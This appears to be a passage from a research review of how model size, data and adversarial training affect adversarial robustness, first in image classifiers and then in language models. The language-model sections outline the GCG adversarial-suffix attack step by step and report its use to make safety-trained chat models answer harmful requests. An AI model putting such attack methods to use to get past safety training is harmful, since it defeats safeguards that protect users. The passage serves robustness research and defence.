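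This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18 and their networks would belong to the second group. More features also don't have to mean more interference. A layer with 100 neurons could go from 40 effective features to 80 and still have room for all of them at right angles. Above 100, some overlap is unavoidable, but the harm depends on which features overlap and whether they affect the decision.

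Stevinson and colleagues give a small example with three classes in two dimensions. The directions for the first two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third points along (1, 1), it is perpendicular to the difference between the first two, so an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If the third points along (1, −1), the same attack changes that evidence strongly. Both networks have 1.5 classes per dimension, so counting features doesn't distinguish them.

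Bereska and colleagues also report that dropout reduced the number of effective features. In Burkard and Lagesse's sweep, dropout on the input pixels had one of the largest benefits, but dropout on the fully connected layer had only a small one, which suggests that fewer features don't always mean more robustness. The number of effective features also fell sharply during grokking, so superposition is a possible contributor to delayed robustness. Testing that would require tracking feature overlap and robust accuracy in the same training run, using an attack that still works as the network's outputs grow.

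## Do the trends hold for much larger models?

Larger models are usually more robust, but the gain depends heavily on the training data and on whether the models are compared at equal compute. Adversarially trained image classifiers improve slowly with size, and a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one with the same compute. In language models, size alone is an unreliable defence, though larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust. The robustness sweeps described here stop at 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models in use today.

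The evidence comes from controlled scaling studies, in which researchers train one design at several sizes with one recipe, and from comparisons of published models, which usually differ in data, training objective and architecture as well as size. These comparisons take less compute and can include much larger models, but they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that minor changes to the training scheme and to a network's first layers significantly affected robustness. Recent collections also mix size with other differences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four adversarially trained ImageNet models, and the smallest, a ResNet-101, was trained on a shorter schedule and with a different optimizer than the other three.

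### A line through 36 published models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. For a model with N parameters, they fitted this line, in percent:

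$$\text{attack success rate}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N.$$

The line gives about 42% at 25 million parameters and 20% at 1.1 billion. It reaches zero at about 35 billion and is negative beyond that, so the trend can't hold for much larger models.

Individual models are often far from the line. The measured rates below are averages of the paper's six attack categories.

| Model | Parameters | Measured | Fitted |
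|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 33% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 48% | 42% |
| BEiTv2-B, with extra labelled images | 86 million | 20% | 35% |
| DINOv1-B | 87 million | 46% | 35% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 10% | 20% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 32% | 14% |

BEiTv2-B and DINOv1-B are almost the same size, but their results differ by about 26 points, more than the trend line drops between 25 million and 1.1 billion parameters. PaliGemma is over a hundred times larger than DINOv2-S but at most one point better.

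Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, with a correlation of 0.59. To separate the two effects, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once and found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. The fit doesn't account for differences in architecture, image quality or training objective. The researchers also adapted some models to ImageNet by training only a final layer, and had others match images to class names without further training.

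Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, but the benefit of size varies between families. The four DINOv2 models used the same 142 million images, and their attack success rate fell from 33% to 22%, 13% and 10% as size increased. But in a pair of vision transformers with the same training data, going from 88 to 307 million parameters lowered the rate only from 41% to 40%, while the line predicts a drop of seven points.

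The attacks are also quite different from PGD, because they don't limit the size of a change or search for the worst one. The six categories are random colour and brightness changes, two types of geometric mask, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. The random colour and brightness changes fooled ResNet-50 on only 7% of the images it had classified correctly, whereas PGD at the usual ε fools networks with standard training on almost every image.

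The line therefore gives almost no evidence about worst-case small perturbations. None of the 36 models had adversarial training against such perturbations, so a strong ℓ∞ attack would probably reduce most of them to near-zero accuracy, whatever their size. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

### Fine-tuning larger networks for robustness

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does use worst-case attacks. It takes 40 published networks with 5 to 90 million parameters and adversarially trains each one on six small image datasets, tuning the training settings separately for each combination of network, loss and dataset. Its tests include clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack under three norms.

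Larger networks did better when all their weights could change for 50 epochs. One of the closest comparisons is between two sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, with the same pretraining data and TRADES fine-tuning. Average accuracy over all datasets and tests was 50% for the version with 25 to 30 million parameters and 66% for the one with 80 to 90 million. (These averages are calculated from the study's total scores and include clean accuracy.)

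Architecture, loss and pretraining all affected how much size helped. One network that combined convolution with attention ranked 18th of 80 combinations of network and loss with only 5 to 10 million parameters. The advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training grew with network size, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks need stronger regularization. Going from medium to large networks raised the average score by 43% after ordinary supervised pretraining but only 12% after adversarial pretraining, because the adversarially pretrained medium networks were already good.

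The study may even understate the benefit of size, because it gave each combination a fixed compute budget for tuning instead of a fixed number of trials, so the large networks probably had fewer trials. But its networks have at most 90 million parameters, fewer than some in Gowal and colleagues' 2020 grid.

### One recipe, from 6 to 316 million parameters

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a large controlled study on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, with almost no repeats. They used TRADES for every network and retuned the learning rate and batch size only for different amounts of data. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

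$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

A larger network reduces only the first term. If the second term is much bigger, more parameters hardly help, and the researcher needs more images instead. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling the network's size with a fixed amount of compute halves the number of images.

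For good synthetic images, the best split was to increase the two at nearly the same rate:

$$N\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D\propto C^{0.52},$$

where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.0 times larger and trains on 3.3 times as many images. Poor images were less worth adding. With the worst set, a simpler version of the analysis gave an exponent of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for data.

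This formula implies that the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the WRN-70-16. The new network was also deeper and half as wide, and Huang, Lu and colleagues had found that such a shape improves robustness by itself, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

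The formula has no separate terms for depth and width, although networks of equal size can differ by several points because of their shape. The study also kept the TRADES regularization weight at 5 for every width, which may have held back the widest networks.

### A ceiling near 90%

The best network in the study, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7% robust accuracy. The fitted formula predicts that even perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute would raise this only to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the compute used for their best model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so it mainly illustrates how slowly robustness was growing under this recipe.

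To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. From these labels, the researchers classified 727 images as invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. If people would have correctly labelled the 7,371 test images that did not fool the network, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

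Part of the ceiling therefore comes from the threat model. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can sometimes change what a 32 × 32 image shows, and then no classifier should be judged against the original label. But the close match between the two estimates may be partly luck. There were only three human participants, all from the research team.

*MeanSparse* (2024) tries to improve on the 73.7% result by modifying a trained WRN-94-16 to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average. The modified network reached 78.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so this isn't comparable with the earlier record. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leaderboard lists a network with the same modification at 44.8% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under an attack adapted to it. The unmodified network scores 42.7% under the best known attack, so the apparent gain disappears under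 the adapted attack.

Progress on ImageNet has been clearer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer of about a billion parameters on a web-scale image collection and beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. Earlier researchers had mostly used smaller models on ImageNet, and this result shows that robustness there could still rise a long way. It's unclear how much of the gain came from size, because the data and training method changed too.

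### What is a small change to a text?

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't change by a small amount such as 1/255, so researchers limit which edits an attacker may make to text. The attacker might replace a few words, as in Raina and colleagues' experiments, or add a short string without changing the original text.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mainly used added strings. Their attacker appends a fixed number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the end of the text. The added tokens can be any nonsense as long as the correct label stays the same. For example, an email that is spam is still spam with ten odd tokens after it. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, works as follows:

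1. Start with ten arbitrary tokens.
2. Use the gradient of the loss to find promising replacements for single tokens.
3. Test a set of these replacements and keep the best one.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of iterations.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ suffixes of ten tokens. No attack can try them all, so the robustness measured for text depends on the number of search iterations as well as the suffix length.

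### Size before adversarial training

Howe and colleagues attacked ten Pythia language models, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data. They first fine-tuned each model as a classifier on ordinary examples from six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The comparison is controlled, and clean accuracy was fairly similar across sizes on several of the tasks.

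Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. For film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. For spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were more robust on two of four classification tasks.

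The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would answer harmful requests after an attack. Larger models were consistently more robust, but this may be because the models had already been through safety training. The test set also differed between sizes, because the researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, and smaller models refused fewer.

### Size after adversarial training

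Adversarial training helped at every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round took much more. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training didn't increase it. A large model would therefore be the better choice when adversarial examples are scarce, but a small model would be better when compute is limited.

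Size also helped when the attack string appeared in a new position. After training against suffixes, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text, but the defence did not reliably carry over to strings at the beginning at any model size.

Attackers can also use more compute. At each size tested, when the compute for adversarial training doubled, attackers could keep a 2% success rate without doubling theirs. Larger models took more compute to attack, partly because each query to them does. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but their experiments don't reach that point.

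### How the cost of robustness grows

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the public Pythia data to measure how fast the resources needed for defence grow. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, which prevents a researcher from choosing the target or fit that gives the neatest trend.

The main analysis covers spam detection at eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs per size. A model met the target when 128 iterations of GCG succeeded against at most 10% of examples and still did so at the next checkpoint. Clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs met the target, and the compute needed for defence, including the search for adversarial examples, grew as

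$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, since every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. The fits therefore imply the following changes when a model becomes ten times larger:

| Cost of reaching the target | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Falls by 62% |
| Total defence compute | Four times as much |
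| Defence compute as a share of pretraining compute | Falls by 60% |

Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. So size helps per training example and relative to pretraining compute, but not per unit of compute spent on defence.

The other three tasks gave exponents from 0.35 to 0.49, although the interval for one was too wide for a firm conclusion. The result depends on the training attack, since no model of any size reached the target against GCG when trained on random suffixes instead of GCG suffixes.

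The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest models had 60 rounds and the largest only five, and the training attack grew stronger over each run. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they appeared to need and made the 0.60 exponent too low. The four smallest sizes did share one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low. There was also weak evidence that the compute needed rises faster among the larger models (p = 0.06). If that is real, extending the 0.60 exponent to models a hundred times larger would underestimate the compute needed to defend them.
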